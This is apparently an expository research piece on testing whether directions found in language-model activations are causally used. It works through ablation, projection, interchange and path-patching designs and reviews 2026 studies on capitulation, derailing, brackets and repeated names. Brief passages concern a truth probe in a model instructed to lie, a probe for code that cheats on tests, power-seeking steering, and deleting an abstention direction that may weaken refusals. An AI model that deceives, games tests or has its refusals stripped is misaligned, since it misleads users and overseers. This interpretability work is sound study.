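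- the estimand, which is the quantity that would answer the question if someone could compute it exactly
- the intervention class, which is the set of edits they need to estimate that quantity
- the equivalence class, which is the set of explanations that their evidence cannot separate

Liu's ablation sets the component along the overthinking direction to zero at layer 16 and measures the average change in accuracy on medical exam questions. But the claim that the model uses a record of its own overthinking is about how its answers would change if only that record changed. The ablation affects everything the model stores along the direction, so the result is consistent with case A, case B, a mixture of the two, or a fitted direction that picks up medical content the model stores separately.

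Joshi and colleagues compare such explanations to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Researchers often word their claims as if they had already run the test that would distinguish the explanations. Joshi and colleagues judged that about half of 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals could suggest more than the experiments had shown. They inferred the strength of each claim from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so the figure reflects ambiguous wording more than wrong results.

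Five other experiments should give different results in the two cases. In case A, the evidence t lies along (1, 0), the failure feature f lies along (0.6, 0.8), and the reader is (1, 0). In case B, f lies along (0, 1) and the reader is (0.64, 0.36). Both networks answer yes when the reading is above 0.8.

### Deleting the direction where the feature does not vary

On inputs without the failure feature, deleting the direction can lower the reading in case A but not in case B. Any damage on these inputs therefore suggests that the direction carries something else the task needs.

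However, an absent feature may not have a value of zero, so it is safer to choose inputs on which the feature has the same value and replace the component with its average over those inputs. If f is always 1, the component in case B is always 1 too, and the replacement changes nothing. In case A, the component is 1 when t = 0 and 1.6 when t = 1. Replacing both with their average, 1.3, changes the readings from 0.6 and 1.6 to 0.78 and 1.42.

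Those new readings are still on the correct sides of the threshold, so accuracy would not fall. The researcher would see the damage only with a more sensitive measure, such as the probability of the correct answer.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, ran a related experiment in which they steered along a feature direction instead of ablating it. They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards power-seeking while it solved 100 school mathematics problems, a task that should not depend on power-seeking. Accuracy fell from 75% to 53%, and 11% of the answers wrongly described the problem as missing necessary information. One problem gave the price of a pizza delivery as $15, and the model replied that the price was missing.

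The steering evidently disrupted the model's access to the numbers in the problem. This supports the claim that an edit named after one feature can damage an unrelated task. It is weaker evidence about ablation, because steering adds content that may itself interfere with the task.

The main difficulty with this design is finding inputs on which the feature is constant. A probe may miss a feature stored in a form it cannot read. The chosen inputs may also be easier than the others, so the network could lose some evidence and still answer correctly. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that the direction carried only the feature.

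### Removing the part shared with the task

If a researcher already knows a direction u that carries task content, they can subtract the failure direction's overlap with it:

d' = d − u(u·d)

They then scale d' to length one and delete only that direction. With u = (1, 0), the remainder in both cases is (0, 1). Deleting it leaves the reading in case A unchanged, but in case B it still lowers the reading from 1 to 0.64 when t and f are both present. The result therefore favours use if the damage remains after the subtraction, and a shared subspace if it disappears.

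*Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) applied the same projection to steering vectors. Researchers often build these vectors by averaging activations over answers that show the target behaviour, such as using many emojis. Ye and colleagues suspected that the vectors work partly because they include a signal that the model is about to produce the behaviour. They estimated this execution signal from activations just before the behaviour appears, for example at "my" in a sentence likely to continue with "dog". They then removed it from the vectors and steered again. The table gives the share of outputs that showed the target behaviour and were still readable.

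| Model | Vector from prompts and answers, before → after | Vector from answers alone, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 52.1% → 30.5% | 28.1% → 20.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.1% → 14.9% | 11.9% → 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.7% → 33.4% | 19.3% → 12.3% |

The vectors built from prompts and answers lost 35% to 41% of their success when the execution signal was removed, so part of their effect came from content other than what they are named for. But removing any direction that makes up much of a vector would weaken it. Removing an unrelated direction that overlaps the vectors just as much would show how much of the loss was specific to the execution signal.

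Ye and colleagues also removed shared content before fitting the vector. They recorded the activation at the end of a prompt that called for the behaviour, then subtracted the activation from a prompt with the same final question and unfinished answer but without that request. In Gemma, this raised the success of mean-based vectors from 60.1%, with ordinary contrasts between positive and negative examples, to 86.3%. The subtraction works without a known task direction but requires two inputs with the same task content.

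A direction labelled "risk" can also carry other features. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four models in games where turning over more cards or pumping up a balloon further could increase both the reward and the risk of losing it. Some of their "risk" directions came from instructions such as "Flip as many cards as possible", and others were fitted to the models' own choices. They then subtracted twelve shortcut directions, which represented things like large quantities and response format, from the risk directions. The instruction-based directions kept only 32% of their effect on the games, mostly because they lost their quantity cues, while the choice-based directions kept 74%.

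In the power-seeking experiment, subtraction removed most of the damage and kept nearly all of the intended effect. An attention head selects which earlier tokens to read by comparing a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier one. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik steered the queries, then removed the parts of the steering vector that tended to move attention away from tokens the heads relied on in ordinary tasks. Accuracy rose from 53% to 70%, while the average power-seeking score hardly changed, from 2.50 to 2.43, compared with 1.15 for the unsteered model.

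A cruder subtraction eliminated most of the steering effect along with the damage. It removed the directions along which the keys varied most, regardless of token, and directions that accounted for only 20% of the variation were enough to produce this result. A researcher who subtracts too broad a task subspace may likewise remove the feature under test. Deleting the remainder would then do no harm, even if the network used the feature.

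The same error can occur even when the task direction is exact. With a threshold of 1.2 instead of 0.8, the network in case A uses f, but only through its overlap with t. Deleting the remainder, (0, 1), still changes nothing.

Subtracting too little causes the opposite error, because the remainder still contains task content. Kocielnik and colleagues found that directions based on descriptions of risk-taking people kept 72% of their effect on questionnaire answers when other groups of directions were removed one at a time, but only 7% when all those groups were removed together. Several task directions can share much of their content, so a researcher needs to subtract them together.

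Moreover, these experiments subtracted directions from a steering vector, whereas ablation changes the activations. When Kocielnik and colleagues deleted the twelve shortcut directions from the activations, steering had almost no effect on the questionnaires, while deleting random subspaces of the same size changed little. The deletion also changed the unsteered models' answers, so the researchers warn that it may have disrupted the models' ability to answer at all.

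### Exchanging the feature's value

Instead of deleting the component along d, a researcher can replace it with the component from another input, whose activation is s:

h' = h + d(d·s − d·h)

The two inputs should differ in the feature and match in everything else the task needs. Suppose both have t = 1, but the first has f = 0 and the second has f = 1. In case B, copying the second input's component into the first raises the reading from 0.64 to 1 and changes the answer from no to yes. In case A, the reading rises from 1 to 1.6, but the answer stays yes. Unlike deletion, the exchange therefore tests whether the answer changes with the feature.

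If the inputs are not well matched, the exchange can transfer task content instead. In case A, an input with t = 0 and f = 1 has a reading of 0.6, so the answer is no. Copying in the component from an input with t = 1 and f = 1 raises the reading to 0.96 and changes the answer to yes, even though f is the same in both inputs.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses matched pairs of problems to test whether a model uses the carry from one column of a sum to the next. The carry into one column differs within each pair, but the digit written just before that column and the carry out of it are the same. The sums 3142 + 2513 = 5655 and 3147 + 2518 = 5665 would form such a pair. Both have 5 in the units column, but only the second carries a 1 into the tens, and the answers differ only in the tens digit. If exchanging the carry changes that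 digit as predicted, differences in the other digits of the answer cannot explain the change.

That study did not choose its directions by subtracting averages. It used a form of distributed alignment search (DAS), a method introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). DAS looks for a subspace whose contents control the output when a researcher exchanges them between inputs:

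1. Choose pairs of inputs and work out what the network should answer if the exchange transfers only the feature.
2. Rotate the activations into new coordinates, exchange k of these coordinates between the two inputs, and rotate back.
3. Run the rest of the network and compare its answer with the predicted one.
4. Adjust the rotation to make the predicted answers more likely, without changing the network's weights.

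*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) describes the usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, as the share of exchanges that produce the predicted answer. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) compares the method to a test in a debugger. A programmer pauses a program on two inputs, copies a variable from the second run into the first, and checks whether the first run now gives the second run's output.

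Exchange experiments can give very different results when the subspace is learned. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, used sentences in which an object has one colour in reality and another in, say, a painting, and tried to switch which colour Qwen2.5-3B named. Exchanging the component along a difference-in-means direction succeeded 58.3% of the time, the same rate as for a random direction. The rate was 88.3% for a direction learned with DAS and 100% for a learned four-dimensional subspace. So when a difference-in-means direction works no better than a random one, the network may still use the feature in a form that the direction doesn't capture.

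But a successful exchange doesn't show that researchers have labelled the subspace correctly. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* (ICML 2026) applied DAS to three models that judged whether arithmetic statements were correct. It found a subspace that seemed to represent arithmetic truth, since editing it could steer wrong judgements towards correct ones. On new examples, however, a probe on the subspace detected whether a statement was true no better than chance, while another probe detected the model's own prediction perfectly. The paper concludes that the subspace encodes a bias in the model's prediction.

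A subspace that holds the answer the model is about to give will pass almost any exchange test. If it holds "false", copying it into another run makes the model answer "false", whether or not the statement is false. The model's answer matches the truth whenever the model is right, so the test has to include cases where the model is wrong. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* trained its subspace only on programs that the model had classified correctly, so the model's verdict always matched the program's actual correctness during training. The paper therefore claims only that the subspace controls the verdict.

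The paper that introduced DAS had found a similar problem with a subspace that appeared to represent whether one word's meaning entails another's. The subspace consisted of smaller parts that represented the words' identities.

The arithmetic study also found that asking the models to reason step by step improved their answers by bypassing the subspace. A subspace can therefore control an answer in one setting without being necessary in another. This matters for the overthinking direction because the medical model also reasons step by step.

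Finally, exchanging values can create combinations that the network never produces. Makelov and colleagues showed that an exchange can then take effect through a dormant pathway, and Grant and colleagues include DAS among methods that can move activations away from their natural range. Matching the inputs closely reduces this risk because the exchanged value is more likely to fit the rest of the activation.

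### Hiding the direction from one component at a time

Ordinary ablation changes the residual stream for every later component. A researcher can instead give one attention head or MLP block a copy of the activation with the direction removed, while all the others receive the original. This is a form of path patching, which tests the effect of information traveling along one route through the network.

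Suppose one component of the medical model chooses an answer option from the clinical findings, and another makes the model recheck its work when the reasoning seems to be failing. If removing the direction from the first component's input causes the damage, the direction probably carries medical content, whereas if removing it from the second's does, the model is more likely to be using a record of failure.

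*Don't Lose Focus* offers a partial example, because changing a head's query affects which tokens the head attends to but leaves the residual stream it reads unchanged. Only 10% to 20% of heads had a high risk of attending too little to important tokens. When Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik steered a model on questions about truthfulness, correcting the vector in at most the riskiest 10% of heads recovered most of the lost performance on other tasks. The damage therefore passed mainly through a small share of the heads, which they had identified by their role in ordinary tasks.

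This design requires some knowledge of what the later components do. It cannot separate the two explanations if a single component reads both kinds of content, as in case B. Backup components may also hide the effect unless the researcher blocks them at the same time.

### Testing two directions on two tasks

In a double dissociation, damaging one part of a system impairs one task but not another, and damaging a second part does the reverse. To look for one here, a researcher needs a second task that depends on the failure feature, such as judging whether a piece of reasoning has gone wrong. They then delete the failure direction and the evidence direction in separate runs and test the network on both tasks each time.

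Suppose the network does this second task by reading along f's own direction. The two cases then give different patterns:

| Deleted direction | Case A, shared subspace | Case B, use |
|---|---|---|
| Failure direction | Both tasks suffer | Both tasks suffer |
| Evidence direction | Both tasks suffer | Only the main task suffers |

In case A, each deletion removes 36% of the other feature's reading. In case B, the main task needs both features, but judging the reasoning needs only f. A full double dissociation, in which each deletion harms only the deleted feature's task, would count against both explanations.

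Steele and colleagues found such a pattern by exchanging values instead of deleting them. They gave models a rule that sent blue and green objects to Anna, and red and brown objects to Ben. They trained one subspace to change the colour a model reported, and another to change the person it chose.

| Model | Exchanged subspace | Reported colour changed | Chosen person changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Trained on colour | 100% | 0% |
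| Qwen2.5-3B | Trained on person | 32% | 100% |
| Falcon3-3B | Trained on colour | 100% | 49% |
| Falcon3-3B | Trained on person | 29% | 100% |

Editing Qwen could completely change the colour it reported without changing how it applied the rule. The separation was only partial in Falcon3, and each figure for Qwen comes from one training run. Steele and colleagues normally edited Qwen at layer 34 of 36, when the model may already have computed separate answers to the two questions. The result is stronger evidence that different subspaces control the two answers than that the model keeps two records of colour from the start.

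The risk-taking study found a similar separation with steering. Directions fitted to the models' own choices changed how the models played in all 16 combinations of method, model and game, but had weak and inconsistent effects on questionnaire answers. Directions based on descriptions of personality or attitudes to risk changed questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations and changed play in none. Someone who tested only the questionnaires would have wrongly expected the second group of directions to affect how the models played.

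A badly fitted direction can produce the same pattern of damage as use. Suppose the network stores t and f at right angles and the main task ignores f, but the researcher's failure direction points partly along t, as the direction fitted to failed answers did. Deleting that failure direction harms both tasks, while deleting an accurate evidence direction harms only the main task, as in case B.

### Counting corrected and damaged answers

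Any of these experiments can mislead if the researcher reports only an average. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a sparse autoencoder feature that seemed important for completing sentences with the right name, but was involved only when the names appeared in one of their two possible orders. In another experiment, stronger steering steadily raised the average probability of the intended answers about gun rights, but lowered it for a substantial fraction of the questions.

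*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* recommends reporting how much the effects vary as well as their average. For an ablation, the simplest way is to count corrected and damaged answers separately. Liu's deletion damaged 177 answers. If it had also corrected 177, accuracy would not have changed, even though 354 answers would have.

The counts are more informative than the rates because the unedited model had about twice as many right answers as wrong ones. Two equally accurate runs that differ only by chance would, on average, change as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so a larger share of the wrong answers would change even if the deletion did nothing. The deletion corrected 31.3% of the wrong answers and damaged 20.7% of the right ones, but that difference doesn't show that it helped.

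The researcher should also check whether the edit favours a particular option. Liu found that some steering experiments changed 38% to 56% of answers and shifted them towards one option, which received 33% to 52% of all answers. An edit that makes the model choose option C more often will correct some wrong answers merely because C was the right answer to those questions.

The researcher can then use separate counts to see which answers the deletion damages. If the medical model uses a record that its reasoning is going wrong, deleting that record should mainly affect answers in which a failure is developing. If the direction carries medical evidence, deleting it should also affect sound answers, especially those that the evidence only narrowly supports. The researcher could group questions by how often the unedited model gets them right, and subtract the changes that occur between two unedited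 runs. They should choose the groups before seeing the results, because searching through many groupings is likely to produce some pattern by chance.

### Predictions for the overthinking direction

Liu ran none of the five experiments on the overthinking direction and lists DAS and path patching among the methods still to try. The predictions below test whether the model uses a record of its reasoning going wrong, a narrower claim than Liu's alternative that correct reasoning requires the direction.

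To find medical-evidence directions, a researcher could change one clinical finding in a question so that a different option becomes correct, then compare the activations for the two versions. Subtracting Liu's general difference between correct and incorrect answers would be less useful, because that difference could contain the record of failure.

For the test on inputs without the feature, a researcher could use questions the model always answers correctly, and measure both accuracy and the probability of the correct option. The end of the question would be a poor place for this test, even though Liu's probe could barely predict overthinking there, because the same deletion might remove something unrelated.

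The second task in a double dissociation should not require medical knowledge, because if it did, deleting medical evidence would harm both tasks under either explanation. Spotting errors in logic puzzles might work. Liu's probe for overthinking in medicine also had 61.4% balanced accuracy on science and mathematics questions, so at least part of the signal is not specific to medicine. Refusal would be a poor second task because its direction has almost no overlap with the overthinking direction, so a separation between them would not show what the overthinking direction carries.

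These predictions assume that any overlap is in the model itself. If the model stores the two kinds of content separately and only the fitted direction mixes them, the double dissociation could wrongly suggest that the model uses the direction.

| Proposed experiment | Prediction if the model uses a record of failure | Prediction if the direction shares a subspace with medical content |
|---|---|---|
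| On questions the model always gets right, replace the component with its average for correct answers | Little or no change | The probability of the correct option falls |
| Subtract the overlap with medical-evidence directions, then delete the remainder | Accuracy still falls | Most of the 3.6-point loss disappears |
| Exchange the component between two attempts at the same question with equally good medical evidence, only one of which is going wrong | The model's later reasoning or answer follows the exchanged value | The answers mostly stay the same |
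| Hide the direction only from components that use medical evidence, then only from those that respond to failing reasoning | Most of the loss comes from hiding it from components that respond to failing reasoning | Most of the loss comes from hiding it from components that use medical evidence |
| Delete the overthinking direction and a medical-evidence direction in separate runs, and test medical questions and error-spotting in logic puzzles | Deleting the overthinking direction harms both tasks, while deleting the medical direction harms only medicine | Each deletion harms both tasks |

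## What have stricter tests found about directions said to drive behaviour?

When Liu deleted the overthinking direction, accuracy fell overall. If the direction drove overthinking, deleting it should have reduced overthinking in particular. Five other experiments from 2026 tested for more specific effects. They covered chatbots that give up correct answers, chatbots that ask questions instead of doing a task, a model's answers to true-or-false questions, bracket matching in small networks, and a partly trained model that favours the wrong name.

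### Giving up a correct answer

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, required a capitulation direction to predict capitulation on new questions before they deleted it. They set this requirement because of a pilot with 52 replies, half of which gave way to the user. In the pilot, the fitted direction ranked replies that gave way above replies that held firm 81% of the time. This fell to 53%, close to chance, on questions left out of the fitting. With 1,536 numbers per activation and so few replies, a difference in means will separate almost any two groups, even arbitrary ones.

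Aamir and Bin Adil therefore decided in advance to delete a direction only if it ranked at least 70% of pairs correctly on held-out questions and clearly beat directions fitted to shuffled labels. They deleted neither model's direction, because the two ranked only 58% and 55% of pairs correctly. They did predict that deleting a direction that failed the test would have no effect.

In their later study, Aamir and Bin Adil applied the gate to eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered trivia questions and then faced four kinds of objection: plain doubt, a claim of expertise, an emotional appeal, and a report that other people disagreed. Aamir and Bin Adil fitted each direction by comparing replies to the same question, then tested the effect of deleting it on other questions. The three models with at least 7 billion parameters passed the gate, and the five smaller ones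 failed. The table covers the three models in which they deleted the direction.

| Model | Pairs ranked correctly | Correct answers reversed before deletion | Change after deletion, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.8% | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.0% | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 63.2% | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the deletion prevented about a quarter of the reversals. The share of replies that dropped the answer without offering another also fell, from 2.0% to 1.5%, so the decrease in reversals did not come from more non-answers.

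Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the wider the margin by which a direction passes the gate, the more likely its deletion is to have an effect. Three models are weak evidence for that pattern. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes a reduction as large as 5.9 points, and the two Qwen results differ by only 2.7 points, with a standard error of about the same size. The Llama result is more precise and rules out an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. But the Llama direction had passed the gate, so deletion had a detectable effect in only one of the two models whose directions passed. The software for the Llama test also produced repetitive loops in 13% of replies, with and without the deletion. Aamir and Bin Adil had planned a third test, in Qwen2.5-14B, which passed at 72.0%, but they postponed it to limit spending. They expect it to show no effect.

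They also don't report deleting a random direction from Qwen2.5-7B. Their control was deleting the failed direction from Qwen2.5-1.5B, which did no harm, but that can't show how Qwen2.5-7B would respond to losing an unrelated direction.

Even if the effect is specific, the direction may represent something other than a tendency to capitulate. The data contain only one reply for each combination of question and objection, so when a model gave way in one reply to a question and held firm in another, it was responding to different kinds of objection. The fitted direction may partly reflect the kind of objection. To check this, Aamir and Bin Adil fitted a separate direction within each kind. In Qwen2.5-7B, these directions overlapped by 0.10 to 0.50, so they have something in common, though some pairs share little.

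The test also covered only answers that were initially correct. The edited model may have become less likely to correct its wrong answers too, in which case the direction would carry a general response to objections. The experiment gives moderate evidence that reversals in Qwen2.5-7B depend on something along the direction. Aamir and Bin Adil claim only that the direction is causally involved in one model.

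### Asking a question instead of answering

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) found a larger effect. The experiment used 100 everyday requests, such as comforting a friend whose father has just died. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct "derailed" on 42 of them, mostly by asking a clarifying question instead of writing what the user wanted. A panel of language models labelled the replies.

Jalal-Kamali fitted a difference-in-means direction to half of the requests, using activations from just before the model began its reply, then deleted that direction at every layer while the model answered the other half. A second run swapped the two halves.

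| Edit | Derailed replies, first test | Derailed replies, second test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| Delete the fitted direction | 9 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Delete a random direction | 19 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

In the first test, deleting the direction stopped 14 replies from derailing and made two others derail. In the second, it stopped 18 and made none derail. The two halves produced similar directions, with an overlap of 0.82. Adding the direction raised the derailment rate from 40% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero.

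Deleting a random direction affected the model, changing the wording of 42 replies in one test and 44 in the other, but it hardly changed how often the model derailed. Each test used only one random direction, which is too few to show how the fitted direction ranks among random ones. The comparison with the unedited model is convincing even without these controls.

A result like this is stronger evidence than a general loss of accuracy, because almost any damage to a network can make its answers worse, but few kinds would make it stop asking questions and do the task. Garbled text would probably have raised the derailing count, since that label also covered off-task replies. The explanation for case A doesn't work here either. Deleting the failure direction there spoiled answers by removing some of the evidence they depended on, but losing evidence for a task doesn't normally make a model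 more likely to carry it out.

But the direction is named after the outcome, and the model may be using something that comes earlier. Jalal-Kamali trained a probe on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a much smaller model that had produced none of these replies. The probe used the small model's activations on the same requests to predict which ones would derail the large model. Its balanced accuracy was 72%, compared with 87% for a probe on the large model itself. The small model's activations could only reflect the requests, some of which were more ambiguous than others.

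Llama-3.3-70B might therefore ask a question when it represents a request as lacking detail. Ablating that representation would stop the questions and show that the model uses the feature, but the feature would represent missing detail, not derailing. The ablation would also impair the model's useful ability to notice ambiguity. Whether the result counts as a fix or as damage depends on whether the model should have asked the user.

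The derailing direction might also be broader than its name. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, fitted directions for three reasons not to answer: an ambiguous question, a question about something fictional, and a harmful request. They built each pair of prompts from one template so that little else differed. In Qwen3-4B, the three directions shared a common component, and steering along one of them also changed how often the model withheld answers for the other two reasons. Deleting the derailing direction could likewise weaken a general tendency to hold back, including the refusal of harmful requests. Jalal-Kamali tested the deletion only on the everyday requests, which would not reveal this.

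### Splitting a truth probe into components

Tiwari and colleagues tested which parts of a truth probe's direction matter in a model told to answer deceptively. They split the probe into sparse-autoencoder components, then ranked the components by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how much they influenced the model's answers.

They also deleted the whole probe direction, which shows how much of its effect each set of components accounts for.

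| What they deleted | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 components ranked high for both alignment and influence | 12.1% |
| The 16 components most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random components | 0.7% |

The model gave a valid answer every time, so the changes did not come from broken output. The amount removed doesn't explain the pattern either. Deleting the 16 components that ranked high on both lists changed more answers than deleting the 16 most aligned components, even though the first group made up 5.7% of the activation's length and the second made up 13.9%.

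Choosing components partly for their influence on the answer gives them an advantage in this test. But influence alone was not enough, since the 16 most influential components changed only 5.4% of answers. A set chosen for both alignment and strength of activity changed 17.6%, almost as many as the whole direction. A component can point along the probe and still matter little because it is seldom active. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the components on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the components on both lists still changed more answers than those aligned only with the probe, but the gap narrowed to 12.2% versus 8.5%.

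Deleting the 16 components on both lists did not make the model more honest. Across 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and four the other way, and accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%.

These totals also imply that the deletion mostly changed answers to true statements. The number of right answers fell from 322 to 264, so 74 of the 90 changes made a right answer wrong and 16 made a wrong one right. At least 70 of the 86 changes to "False" must therefore have been on true statements. The unedited model had correctly said "True" at most 322 times, so the deletion reversed more than a fifth of those answers, but it reversed at most about 4% of the model's "True" answers to false statements.

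We would expect that difference if the components are more active on true statements and push the model towards "True", but a constant push towards "True" could also produce it. In that case, setting the components to zero would move every answer towards "False" by a similar amount and change those that were already close to the boundary. The model had instructions to lie, so its "True" answers to true statements may have been its least confident ones. Replacing the components with their averages would keep the constant part of the push and remove only the part that varies between statements. If true statements still changed more often, the evidence that the model uses a truth feature would be much stronger.

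This method also depends on the autoencoder capturing the signal the probe uses. Tiwari and colleagues tried it in Qwen3-8B on a probe that detects code that cheats on programming tests, and the autoencoder preserved only 26% of the probe's signal. Deleting components changed about a third of the probe's decisions on the autoencoder's approximation of the activations, but almost none on the real activations. They treat this as a sign that the method's precondition was not met, and draw no conclusion about the model.

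### Matching brackets

Negative results need the same scrutiny as positive ones. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer to continue strings such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed opening bracket. Probes of the activations could partly read bracket depth and the distance between two brackets in the nested structure.

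In the models trained on harder versions of the task, deleting the depth direction did not reduce accuracy, and neither did deleting a two-dimensional subspace for distance. But blocking the attention link from a closing position to the matching open bracket reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random link.

The random link is a weak control, because the head placed about 98% of its attention on the matching bracket and little on any other position. The conclusion about the link is still convincing, since the model needs information about which type of bracket was opened. Sharma and colleagues also changed the type of an opening bracket and then restored activations from the original string. Restoring them before the second layer's attention step recovered none of the right answers, and restoring them after it recovered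 all of them. One model with a different random start did this work in its first layer instead, so the task does not determine the location.

The conclusion about depth and distance is less secure. Sharma and colleagues fitted their probes to the output of the final layer, after both attention steps. If they deleted the directions there, as their description suggests, the result only shows that the output weights can work without them. The layer mattered in Jiang's experiments on brackets, where deleting depth from a Mamba model did almost nothing at the last layer but serious damage four layers earlier.

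In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues tested the attention step directly by translating the probe's directions into the attention head's queries and keys and removing them there. Attention to the correct bracket fell by 0.778 when they removed 8 dimensions, by 0.816 with 16 and by 0.890 with 32. They accept that the attention step probably uses the decoded directions, so it would be wrong to say the network does not use them.

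They don't report how much attention would have fallen if they had removed random dimensions from the queries and keys instead. That comparison matters in these models, because deleting random subspaces from the activations lowered accuracy by 0.197 for two dimensions and 0.485 for eight, compared with 0.000 and 0.015 for the distance subspace. The activations have only 64 dimensions, so removing 32 takes away half of them. Some of the lost attention may therefore have nothing to do with depth or distance.

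A near-perfect score can also hide damage. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), GPT-2 small scored 99.5% on a copying task. A model that scores this high can become much less confident in its answers without changing any of them, so the study measured the probability of the right answer instead of accuracy. The models trained on harder bracket tasks scored at least 99.8%, so they may have lost some confidence even though their accuracy did not fall.

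### A direction for repeated names

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied a failure that appears early in training and later goes away. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, Pythia-160M gave the correct name a higher score than the repeated one on only 31.7% of prompts.

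One possible cause of the failure is a record, at the second "John", that the name has appeared before. Dahiya and Blondin found a direction there that separated repeated names from new ones. If this record caused the failure, removing it should have helped the model choose the correct name. The table shows how the model's choices changed as they removed more of it.

| Removal strength | Prompts favouring the correct name | Average lead of the correct name's score |
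|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.7% | −0.753 |
| 0.5 | 29.7% | −0.807 |
| 1 | 29.0% | −0.859 |
| 2 | 27.0% | −0.954 |
| 4 | 23.0% | −1.072 |

The failure got worse at every step. Removing random directions, a direction fitted to shuffled labels, or one at right angles to the original barely changed the model's behaviour.

This ablation had the opposite effect from the one the explanation required. Without a prediction about which way the score should move, it could have passed for a success, because ablating a decodable direction had a specific effect and the controls did not. The effect was also small at ordinary strengths. At a strength of 1, the model got about eight fewer of the 300 prompts right, and Dahiya and Blondin had fitted the direction to the same prompts they tested. The partly trained model may already have used the record slightly to favour the correct name, but the attention head that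 later lowers the repeated name's score was not yet doing much and gave the second mention less than 1% of its attention.

Something else at that position was lowering the correct name's lead. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the whole activation there, in three successive layers, with a random vector of the same length, the average lead rose from −0.753 to +0.167. They traced at least part of the failure to 21 attention heads, which they had selected using other prompts. Replacing these heads' outputs with their averages over prompts without a repeated name raised the lead by 0.804 (95% interval 0.529 to 1.132).

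Dahiya and Blondin then tested what the heads carry by changing the name that the heads read at the first mention and leaving the rest of the prompt as it was. The repeated name's score fell by 2.025 and the substituted name's rose by 2.257, so the heads evidently copy whichever name is there. This is much better evidence of use than the deletion, because the output followed the substituted name.

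### Comparing predictions and specificity

The five experiments differ in how much the researchers specified in advance and how closely their controls resembled the edit being tested.

| Experiment | Prediction before the test | Main controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitulation | Directions that fail the gate have no effect | A failed direction in a smaller model | Reversals fell by about a quarter in one of the two models that passed |
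| Derailing | None reported, but a second test on the other half of the requests | One random direction in each test | Derailing fell by more than half both times |
| Truth probe | None reported about which answers would change | Equally many aligned or random components | Answers moved towards "False", mostly on true statements |
| Brackets | None reported | Random subspaces and random links | No loss from deleting directions, near-total loss from blocking one link |
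| Repeated names | Removing the direction should reduce the failure | Shuffled, perpendicular and random directions | The failure grew |

Jalal-Kamali has the strongest evidence that a fitted direction affects the behaviour it is named for, because the effect was large, appeared twice on requests left out of the fitting, and changed the behaviour in the way the name implies. Aamir and Bin Adil planned their test more carefully, but they found a smaller effect, had no control in the same model, and did not find the effect in the other model that passed. Tiwari and colleagues went furthest in separating a direction's contents, but they counted either an increase or a decrease as an effect and explained the shift towards "False" only after seeing it. The bracket experiment is evidence that the network uses an attention link, but it does not settle whether the network uses depth and distance.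 The evidence on repeated names counts against the direction's proposed role and supports another mechanism.

In two of the five experiments, on brackets and on repeated names, the researchers exchanged activations between inputs that differed in a single bracket or name. Neither exchange was along a fitted direction. A similar exchange for capitulation would need two replies to the same question and objection, one in which the model capitulates and one in which it does not. Aamir and Bin Adil always had the model choose its most probable next word, which gives only one reply to each question and objection, so they would have to sample several replies to get such a pair.
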